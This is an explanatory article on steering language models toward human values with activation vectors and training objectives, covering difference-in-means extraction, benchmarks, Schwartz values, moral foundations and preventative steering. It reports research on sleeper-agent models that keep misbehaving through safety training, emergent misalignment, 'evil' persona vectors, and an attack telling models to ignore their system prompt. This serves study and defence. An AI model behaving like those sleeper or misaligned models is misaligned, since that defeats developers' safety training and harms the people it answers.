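# Steering Learned Representations Toward Human Values with Vectors and Training Objectives

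## How values can enter a model's training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A chat assistant is a language model that its developers have trained further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Part of that training concerns values, such as telling the truth, taking harm seriously and treating people fairly. In the usual method, people or another model mark which of several answers is better, and training makes similar answers more likely. Other methods use the numbers that the network computes between question and answer, because some directions in the space of those numbers appear to track concepts such as honesty or care. Researchers can shift a running model's numbers along such a direction, or use the direction to shape what a model learns. They can also add an ethical term to the training objective.

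### What the network computes and what training changes

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. A stack of layers, each a step of computation, then processes these vectors. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. The stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless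 a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can add a vector halfway up the stack in the same way, and every later layer receives the result.

A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. A forward pass, which is one run from input to output, doesn't change the weights, but training does. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output was, and gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs by keeping the original weights fixed and training a pair of thin matrices, whose product acts as a correction to a large weight matrix. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's outputs and training makes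 high-scoring outputs more probable, without a correct answer for the model to copy.

### What training on preferred answers leaves open

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) classifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known way of training on preferred answers, as a behavioural method, meaning that it judges a model only by its inputs and outputs. Representational methods, by contrast, examine and alter activations. Many different internal changes produce the same outputs, which makes judging by outputs unreliable. Suppose that in every pair of answers the preferred one is both more honest and more formally worded. A model that has learned to be honest and a model that has learned to be formal will then have the same loss, so training will not favour either one. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*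 (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that behaviour-level training does not guarantee that the model will keep to the goal.

Some experiments support the worry. Reis and La Cava cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave and that kept misbehaving after several kinds of safety training. They also cite work in which fine-tuning bypassed a model's toxic capabilities without removing them, so a little more training restored the toxicity. Because the sleeper agents were designed to resist safety training, they show that such training can leave a trait in place but provide little evidence of how often it does. Methods that use activations have problems too. Reis and La Cava warn that a concept found inside a model may have little bearing on how it performs a task, and that steering vectors can be unreliable on inputs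 unlike those they came from.

### Origins in 2023

By 2016, before chat assistants, researchers were already changing generated images by moving a network along a direction that corresponded to smiles. For language models, the usual starting point is August 2023, when *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition. The researchers ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued unrelated text. A continuation of "I hate you because" became affectionate. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The method needed one pair of prompts and no training. Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named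 the wider field and divided it into reading (finding the direction for a concept) and control (changing activations along it). The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps this division. Zou, Phan and colleagues targeted safety-relevant concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, and improved the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. They also showed how to train such a change into the weights.

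### Three places to add a value

**The forward pass.** Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ is a value vector, a direction that researchers have estimated to track a value. The simplest way to estimate it is to subtract the average activation on examples without the value from the average on examples with it. The steering coefficient $c$ sets the strength, and a negative $c$ steers away from the value. A larger $c$ strengthens the value in the output but makes the text less fluent and relevant, because later layers then process activations unlike those in training. Turner and colleagues found that steering OPT, an open model from Meta, cut the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer Llama 3, both changes were smaller, with toxicity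 falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

Researchers mostly choose $c$ by trial and error. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tried six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 on a validation set and kept the best. Jin and colleagues instead calculate $c$ for each activation. They train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from an activation how likely the value is to be present, and solve for the smallest $c$ that raises the estimate to a chosen threshold. They set $c$ to zero if the estimate already meets the threshold, or if a separate classifier labels the prompt as unrelated to the value.

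**The loss.** An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the quantity that gradient descent lowers:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training error. $L_{\text{aux}}$ measures how far the model falls short on a second property, for example the distance between its activations and a set of target activations shifted toward honesty. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $L_{\text{aux}}$ counts relative to $L_{\text{task}}$. The value has no influence if $\lambda$ is zero. When $\lambda$ is very high, a slightly better match to the target outweighs worse performance on the task.

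**The reward.** In reinforcement learning the extra term goes into the score:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{ethics}}$$

Suppose an agent can gain 10 points by lying and the ethics term for a lie is −4. With a weight of $\lambda = 1$, the lie nets 6 points and training encourages it; with $\lambda = 3$, it nets −2. If $\lambda$ is too high, an agent may do best by avoiding anything that carries ethical risk. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* used human judgements of the chosen action as the reward. Its agents learned ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, in a multi-armed bandit, a game of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. This kind of reward scores what the agent did, so it affects the activations only through behaviour and has the same ambiguity as training on preferred answers.

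### Steering a finished model and changing its weights

The coefficient $c$ and the weight $\lambda$ both set how much the value counts. Anyone running a steered model can change $c$ from one question to the next, but changing $\lambda$ requires training the model again.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone must apply the vector every time the model runs, and the original behaviour returns without it. Steering is reversible and takes few resources, but it is a poor way to produce a model that follows a value on its own. Training changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the trained model keeps the change. That change is also harder to undo, and it can spread to behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

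Steering and fine-tuning can start from the same material. Zou and colleagues added a vector to the activations of a frozen copy of a model (one whose weights stay fixed during training), then trained low-rank adapters on a second copy until its activations came close to the shifted ones. The adapters can then be merged into the weights, so the effect needs no extra computation at run time. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compares the two methods. For each value, it pairs a response that strongly expresses the value with one that does not, and derives a steering vector from the pairs. It also expands the pairs into full pieces of advice and uses them to train low-rank adapters with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

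### Turning "human values" into something measurable

All of these methods need examples that do and do not express a value, and a way to score the result. *Where do LLM values come from* adopts a common working definition of a model's values as the "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". This definition covers what appears in answers and leaves aside whether a model holds values as a person does. Researchers have mostly borrowed the list of considerations from psychology.

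In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten values by the motivation behind each and says that people in all cultures recognise them.

| Group | Value | What a person who holds it seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| | Hedonism (borders on self-enhancement) | Pleasure |
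| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one |
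| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The ten values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones across from each other. Schwartz (2022) describes two conflicts that people everywhere experience, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. A large part of the theory's appeal for work on vectors is its prediction that vectors for neighbouring values should point in similar directions and vectors for opposed values should not. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that pattern, using a finer version of the theory that splits the ten values into nineteen and adds one more.

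Values are simple to measure in people. The Human Values Scale, which the German social-science institute GESIS documents, has 21 items that respondents rate from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the score for a value is the mean of its two or three items. This method needs some adaptation for models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer on 242 survey items, marks every item as counting for or against one or more of the ten values, and adds up the results. Jin and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to help write 100 open-ended dilemmas per value and to judge whether the steered model's answer put the value first. That is closer to how people use a model, but it relies on another model's interpretation of the value.

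Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, covers something narrower, the intuitions behind moral judgement. It proposes five foundations: care and fairness, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity), which bind groups together. The list is not settled. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a sixth foundation, liberty, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent revisions split fairness into equality and proportionality. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) found that liberals, in the American sense, relied more on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five more equally. The theory describes these profiles without ranking them, so anyone who steers a model toward one is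 taking a side on something people dispute.

The standard questionnaire has 30 scored items, six per moral foundation, so each foundation's total ranges from 6 to 36. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave it to six open models and compared them with 1,282 Norwegians, who averaged about 27 on care and on fairness and 20 to 22 on the rest. Three of the models failed the two attention-check items, though their flat or middling answers could still look close to human on average. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed with 99% probability, but with only 30% when the researchers reversed the answer scale, which suggests it was responding to the digits more than to their meaning. Without checks like these, a human-looking questionnaire profile is weak evidence about a model's values.

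Developers' own documents supply a third kind of list. Anthropic publishes a long description of the character it intends for its model Claude. In this document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from a breakdown of the document into 211 separate values and kept 66 that were concrete, distinct and testable in a single episode. Each of their test scenarios offers exactly two actions, each supported by a different value, and the model has to choose one. The model's score on a value, between 0 and 1, is how closely its actions matched that value, averaged over all the scenarios in which the value was at stake. Liu and colleagues then searched six public collections of preferred answers for examples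 of each value, but they could assemble a training set of 4,000 pairs for only 49 of the 66 because the other 17 were too rare in the data.

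## Extracting a vector for a moral concept

The difference-in-means method subtracts one average activation from another. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes it as the most established way to construct a steering vector. It needs no training, but the choice of texts, tokens and layers affects what the vector tracks.

### Difference in means, step by step

Extraction starts with the contrasting texts, which should ideally differ only in the value. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) completes each situation in two ways, with an option that fits the value and with one that goes against it. The researcher then runs the model on each text and records its activations. Every token has its own activation at every layer, so the researcher must also choose which tokens to keep. Yu and colleagues keep only the last token, whose activation can draw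 on the whole text. Other methods average the activations of all the tokens in an answer.

The subtraction at a given layer is

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

where $\bar{h}_{+}$ is the average activation on texts that express the value and $\bar{h}_{-}$ is the average on the others. Researchers usually then normalise $v$, which means dividing it by its own length, so that a given steering coefficient gives a push of the same size whichever value the vector tracks.

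This yields one vector per layer, and researchers test them to choose which to use. They can pick the layer where the vector best separates new examples, or the layer where adding it changes the model's answers most. Yu and colleagues use the first test to study how a model distinguishes moral concepts and the second to choose where to steer.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations on two honest answers are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and on two dishonest answers (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so

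$$v = (4,1) - (1,2) = (3,-1)$$

The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.16$, and the normalised vector is about (0.95, −0.32).

To read honesty from a new activation, such as (4, 2), one projects it onto $v$ by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by the length of $v$.

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 2 \times (-1)}{3.16} \approx 3.16$$

The honest average projects to 3.48 and the dishonest average to 0.32. The new activation projects well above the midpoint of 1.90, so it counts as honest. The same vector can also steer activations. Adding $v$ once to the dishonest activation (1, 3), which projects to 0, gives (4, 2), the same activation that was classified as honest above.

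The example also shows how a vector can include an unintended feature. Its second number is −1 only because the dishonest answers happened to have higher values there. If that number tracked sentence length, the vector would mix sentence length with honesty, and steering would change both.

### From a trait description to a vector

Writing contrasting texts by hand is slow, so Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated it in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for character traits such as sycophancy. The user supplies a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). Each pair has one prompt with instructions to show the trait and one with instructions to avoid it. The model also writes a scoring guide and 40 questions likely to bring out the trait.

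The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers reserve the other half for evaluation. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the pipeline discards answers that did not follow their prompt. The pipeline then averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and takes the difference in means between the two groups. The researchers test steering at each layer and keep the vector from the layer where it works best. They later used these vectors for preventative steering, which adds the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning.

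The scoring step matters because a model may refuse to play a villain, and including its refusals in the average would weaken the contrast. The vector may still partly track obedience to an instruction to act badly, since only one side of the contrast includes that instruction.

### Other ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. In the worked example, the two honest activations differ only in their first number, so their principal component is (1, 0). This describes only how the honest answers differ from each other. The principal component of all four activations is (3, −1) again, because honesty is the largest source of variation among them, but in ordinary text topic or style may vary more. A principal component also has no natural sign, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) orients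 each vector so that higher projections go with the presence of the concept. The cultural-values study chose difference in means over principal component analysis because it steered more strongly in preliminary tests.

A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and these weights form a vector that points from "absent" to "present". A probe can perfectly separate honest from dishonest in the four example activations using only the first number. Training a probe rewards anything that distinguishes the two groups, whether or not later layers use it.

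A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. It needs no labelled examples. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A researcher who wants a vector for care looks for a feature with a suitable label.

Gradient descent can also learn a vector directly. The researcher freezes the model, adds a vector of adjustable numbers at one layer, and adjusts them until the model produces the wanted answers. This optimises steering itself, but the resulting vector may bring out the right words while having little to do with the value. *Steering Geometry* provides evidence that this happens. It extracted vectors for 20 values from Qwen3.5-9B and compared the similarity of each pair with the similarity that Schwartz's circle predicts.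 In the base model, the rank correlation was 0.46 for difference in means and 0.51 for a method that uses sparse features. For two kinds of vector learned by gradient descent, it was 0.11 and 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero, although these vectors steered the model about as well as the others.

### AxBench and later comparisons

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) ran the first large comparison of these methods. It gave each method up to 144 short training examples for each of 500 concepts and tested it at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google. The detection test measured the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that does not. In the steering test, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of the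 three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Where the vector comes from | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Subtracting averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component | Largest variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Dictionary entry with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
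| Supervised steering vector | Gradient descent on wanted answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| ReFT-r1 | Gradient descent on detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | No vector: the prompt asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Asking the model for the concept worked better than any vector. For extraction, the gap between the detection and steering columns matters more. Probes detected concepts as well as difference in means did, yet steered less than half as well. When Wu and colleagues chose the sparse feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Successful extraction therefore shows that a simple calculation can read the concept from the activations, but not that the model uses that direction when it generates text. Most AxBench concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, are also much narrower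 than values, so the ranking of methods may not hold for honesty or fairness.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for why sparse features had performed poorly. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly promote certain words in the output, and few do both. One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect, and the model eventually began to repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The researchers therefore amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt and measured whether the words associated with it became more likely. Keeping only the features that passed this test raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model. That is well above the 0.322 for difference in means at the same layer, but the comparison favors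 sparse features because each AxBench concept comes from one feature, so dropping weak features also drops the concepts that are hard to steer.

Later work also finds that feature selection matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) raised the score on a small Qwen model from 0.171 to 0.399 by choosing features for their effect on the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. *From Input to Output* (2026) improved on Arad and colleagues' filter by combining evidence about what activates a feature with evidence about what it does to the output. Even so, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports no clear advantage for sparse features in comparable settings and uses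 difference in means.

Sparse features can also clean up a vector from another method. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt each activation from the features that differed most between positive and negative examples, then took the difference in means as usual. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for steering the model's willingness to coordinate with other AIs rose from 38% to as much as 46%, but the rate for steering refusal fell from 34% to 32% even at best. Most of these gains are too small to rely on, because each concept had only 50 test prompts and a single prompt changes the rate by two percentage points.

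Learned vectors, which came last in AxBench, have improved the most since then. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained them with randomly varied steering strengths and a search for good training settings. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model, the same basic loss now gave a score of 0.788, up from 0.024 in AxBench, so much of the original failure evidently came from how the vectors were trained. A new loss raised the score to 0.892. It uses pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the first answer more likely when the vector is present, and the second more likely when that direction is removed from the model's activations.

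Prompting still scored 1.075 there, and it remained ahead on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, by 1.547 to 1.269. Vectors were better at suppressing a behaviour when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. Under this attack, the same Gemma 3 model scored 0.734 for suppression with a vector and 0.275 with a prompt placed before the user's message. Users can contradict a written instruction, but they have no access to a vector that the operator adds to the activations.

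Different methods can also produce different vectors with much the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared difference in means with principal components for several traits. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but their effects on behaviour were statistically equivalent. This may be because neither vector did much in that test, or because many directions lead to the same behaviour. Either way, a vector that works is not necessarily the only direction for its concept.

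### Schwartz values with matched examples and a gate

Jin and colleagues' method, controlled value vector activation, addresses two of the problems above: examples that differ in more than the value, and vectors that make unrelated answers worse.

Researchers first asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express the value of security. The positive texts were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", and only three of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both. A vector extracted from these texts would therefore partly track topics such as online banking. The researchers then had GPT-4o write a variety of positive texts and rewrite each one so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. These two sets shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words. One hundred such pairs were enough for each of Schwartz's ten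 values, and three people who checked a sample of 200 texts judged between 95% and 99% of them suitable.

Jin and colleagues train their probe on these texts, and its normalised list of weights is the vector. If the probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, and a score of $s_0$ corresponds to the chosen probability that the value is present, the smallest sufficient coefficient is

$$c = \frac{s_0 - (w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

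The numerator is how far the activation falls short. Jin and colleagues apply this at every layer where the probe is more than 90% accurate on test examples, except the last five, where steering made the text less fluent.

The gate, the classifier that turns steering off for unrelated prompts, prevents most of the drop in test scores that steering causes. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the unsteered Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.476. With steering always on, the score fell to 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With the gate, it was 0.455. The gate preserves the score only by withholding the vector from these questions, so the experiment does not measure how much knowledge the model loses when a question does involve values and steering stays on. The boundary between related and unrelated prompts is also debatable, since one of the four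 supposedly unrelated subjects was business ethics.

On questions that did involve values, three human raters found that the steered model put the target value first in 79% to 87% of answers, compared with 47% to 52% for difference in means with a fixed coefficient and 30% to 43% for a prompt that asked the model to play someone with that value. The method also worked when the prompt asked for the opposite value. Power was harder to instil than the other values, and the vectors for security and self-direction pointed in similar directions, although the two values are opposed in Schwartz's theory.

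Jin and colleagues steer toward one value at a time. Their early attempts to combine several values gave poor control over the balance between them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* adds the vectors for all the selected values to the activations.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues applied difference in means to all five moral foundations in 14 models. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. The base versions had only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned versions had further training to follow requests. The examples were one-sentence scenes psychologists had written to illustrate violations of each foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini expanded each category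 to more than 200 scenes, and experts reviewed them. In a survey, 39 people rated the new scenes about as wrong as the originals (3.31 versus 3.45 on a five-point scale).

A vector that contrasts scenes of cruelty with neutral text might track rule-breaking in general, because cruel acts also break rules. To control for this, the researchers used scenes of similar length in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. Subtracting the average for these scenes leaves what distinguishes cruelty from odd behaviour.

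They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They had not used these posts to build the vectors, and they gave the models only the text. In every base model, posts labelled with a foundation projected further along its vector than posts without moral content, so the distinction exists before any training on preferred answers. The separation is modest. Among the base models, it was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, where a labelled post projected further than a non-moral one about 66% of the time at the best layer for each foundation, compared with 50% by chance. Instruction tuning strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

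The relations between foundations only partly match the theory. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But sanctity, which should be near them, was separate from the other foundations in 12 models. Fairness was also closer to authority in 12 models than to care, the foundation the theory pairs it with.

For four of the models, Yu and colleagues also looked for the ten sparse features closest to each foundation's vector. Some of these features divided a foundation into sensible parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, separate care features responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Other features had little to do with morality, including an "authority" feature that responded to job titles such as "assistant professor".

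Finally, they steered each model and gave it a moral foundations questionnaire. They tried seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation at that layer, and fitted a straight line to the change in the score for the steered foundation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer gave a close fit with a slope in the expected direction. This standard is lenient because they could choose the best of dozens of layers. The size of the effect varied widely. Instruction tuning raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but it made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. At full strength, a slope of 1.42 moves an answer by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

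Steering at these strengths lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. The sparse features moved the questionnaire score more than the full vector did in 17 of 20 combinations. However, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they also lowered MMLU scores more, by up to 3.45 points compared with 0.6 for the full vector.

The main measure tracks only the foundation being steered, so a vector that raised every rating would also score well. Yu and colleagues ran a further test that controls for this. They steered along the difference between care and authority, gave the models Schwartz's value questionnaire, and scored each answer relative to the model's own average, which removes any general tendency to agree. The theory predicts that benevolence and universalism should rise while tradition and conformity fall. Across six such predictions and 14 models, 76% of the changes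 were in the predicted direction. Answers to a single question about political views shifted as predicted in only four models. All of these scores come from the probabilities the models assign to questionnaire answers, and the study did not test whether steering changes the moral content of what the models write.

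## Adding or removing a vector during training

Steering a finished model does not change its weights. A developer can instead apply a vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The model's behavior then depends on what its weights learned while the vector was present, and the effect can be the opposite of applying the same vector after training.

### Why adding an unwanted trait can reduce it

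Fine-tuning data sometimes teaches a model an unwanted trait along with the intended task. Preventative steering adds $c\,v$, a multiple of the trait's vector, to the activations on every forward pass of fine-tuning, as ordinary steering does when a finished model runs. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training from preferences, gives the usual explanation that the vector removes the model's need to move in that direction to fit the data.

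The smallest possible case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, which equals how strongly it shows the trait, and the training answers show the trait at strength 1. Steering adds $c$, so during training the model shows the trait at strength $w + c$. The loss is the squared distance from the training answers:

$$L = (w + c - 1)^2$$

Its slope with respect to $w$ is $2(w + c - 1)$. Gradient descent keeps changing $w$ until the slope is zero, which happens at

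$$w = 1 - c$$

With $c = 0$, training ends at $w = 1$ and the model has learned the trait fully. With $c = 1$, the vector supplies all of the trait that the data contains, so training ends at $w = 0$. With $c = 2$, the vector supplies twice as much of the trait as the data contains, so training pushes $w$ down to −1. Once the developer removes the vector, only $w$ is left, so the model trained with $c = 2$ leans away from the trait.

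The same formula suggests that subtracting the bad vector during training, though more intuitive, can backfire. With $c = -1$, training ends at $w = 2$. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, saw this happen with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering away from a misalignment direction. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Random vectors of the same size did not raise the rate, and the result held across three training runs at each model size.

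*Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani, 2026) found the effect in only some settings. When a Mistral model was trained on maths answers in equal parts Spanish, French and German, adding the Spanish vector during training made it write less Spanish afterwards, and subtracting the vector made it write much more. But subtracting an "evil" vector while training a Qwen3 model on false trivia answers did not make that model more misaligned.

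### Where a real network departs from this

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured how the vector changes the training signal. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training data full of malicious advice, and an "evil" vector added at one layer. Without the vector, the gradient pushed activations further along the evil direction. As they raised the vector's coefficient, the push weakened, then reversed between 0.5 and 0.75. The training loss was also lowest at 0.75. The one-weight case has both features. At $w = 0$ the loss is $(c-1)^2$, which is lowest at $c = 1$, where the slope changes sign.

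The formula also implies that the starting value of $w$ makes no difference, so steering should reduce a trait even if the model already has it. Grant and colleagues tested this on a model that earlier training had made strongly malicious, training it further on the same kind of data. The model's evil score, on a scale of 0 to 100, ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

However, the one-weight case badly underestimates how much steering is needed. If it were accurate, training at the loss minimum would teach the model none of the trait. But the model scored 63.3 after training at a coefficient of 1, compared with 91.7 after training with no defence. The score was still 33.3 at a coefficient of 2 and only fell to 2.8 at 9.

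A real network can produce a trait in many ways, and the vector covers only one direction at one layer. In a shorter experiment, Grant and colleagues left the activations unchanged and removed the part of the gradient along the evil direction at every layer. The model learned the trait almost as well as before, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Forcing that part of the gradient to point away from evil held the score to 0.5, and forcing it toward evil made a model malicious (97.7) even though its training data was harmless. So the direction affects what the model learns, but the model can learn the trait without it. Forcing the gradient also badly damaged the model, and forcing it toward evil cut the coherence of its answers from 89.4 to 31.0.

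Traits differ as well. For hallucination, the vector shifted the gradient strongly, yet the trained model's score only fell from 99.3 to 86.0.

Strong steering can also block learning that has nothing to do with the trait. To measure this, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should still allow the model to learn. With no defence, the model's later answers were 99.4% capitals. At a coefficient of 2 this fell to 50.8%, and coefficients of 3 or more blocked the capitals as well as nearly all of the malicious behaviour. Simple disruption doesn't explain the protection, since a random vector of the same size left 98% of the malicious behaviour in place.

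### New facts and clean data

Preventative steering comes from *Persona Vectors*, in which Chen and colleagues also automated the extraction of trait vectors. They fine-tuned models on datasets that normally bring out evil, sycophancy or hallucination, including one of flawed medical answers, and added the matching vector during training. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports that steering suppressed the unwanted behaviour and largely preserved scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

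Their September 2025 follow-up applied the method to an ordinary task, teaching a model new facts. A true fact from after a model's training cutoff is much like a made-up one, because neither appears in what the model has learned. Training on new facts can therefore teach the model those facts or teach it to assert claims its training doesn't support. Chen and Arditi wrote 1,000 facts about events after the cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turned each into 20 short conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then compared preventative steering with subtracting the hallucination vector from the fine-tuned model, setting the coefficient for each method to return hallucination to its original level.

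| Model | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 0 | 93% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered when answering | 2.0 | 37% |

Preventative steering is the better of the two methods here, and it left MMLU scores intact, while steering the finished model lowered them. But a drop from 93% to 79% means the model missed about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have learned, even though Chen and Arditi call the method's side effects minor.

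They also tried the method on data that does not encourage the traits: correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. MMLU scores barely moved. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model showed to some degree, fell to about zero. The one-weight case predicts this drop, because training ends at $w = -c$ when the training answers show the trait at strength 0. The change in behaviour came from the vector rather than the data, even if less sycophancy looks like a benefit, and MMLU is not designed to detect changes of that kind.

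### An audit of safety side effects

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such changes in how models respond to harmful requests. They extracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors with Chen and colleagues' pipeline, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on data that shows each trait. During fine-tuning they added the vector at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

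At every coefficient, they measured the trait, coherence, and performance on MMLU and three safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. StrongREJECT scores harmful answers with a rubric. They used the unsafe prompts from XSTest and counted how often the model complied. On all three, a lower number means a safer model.

| Trait | Model | HarmBench attack success at $c=0$ | At $c=3$ | Trait expression at $c=3$ |
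|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
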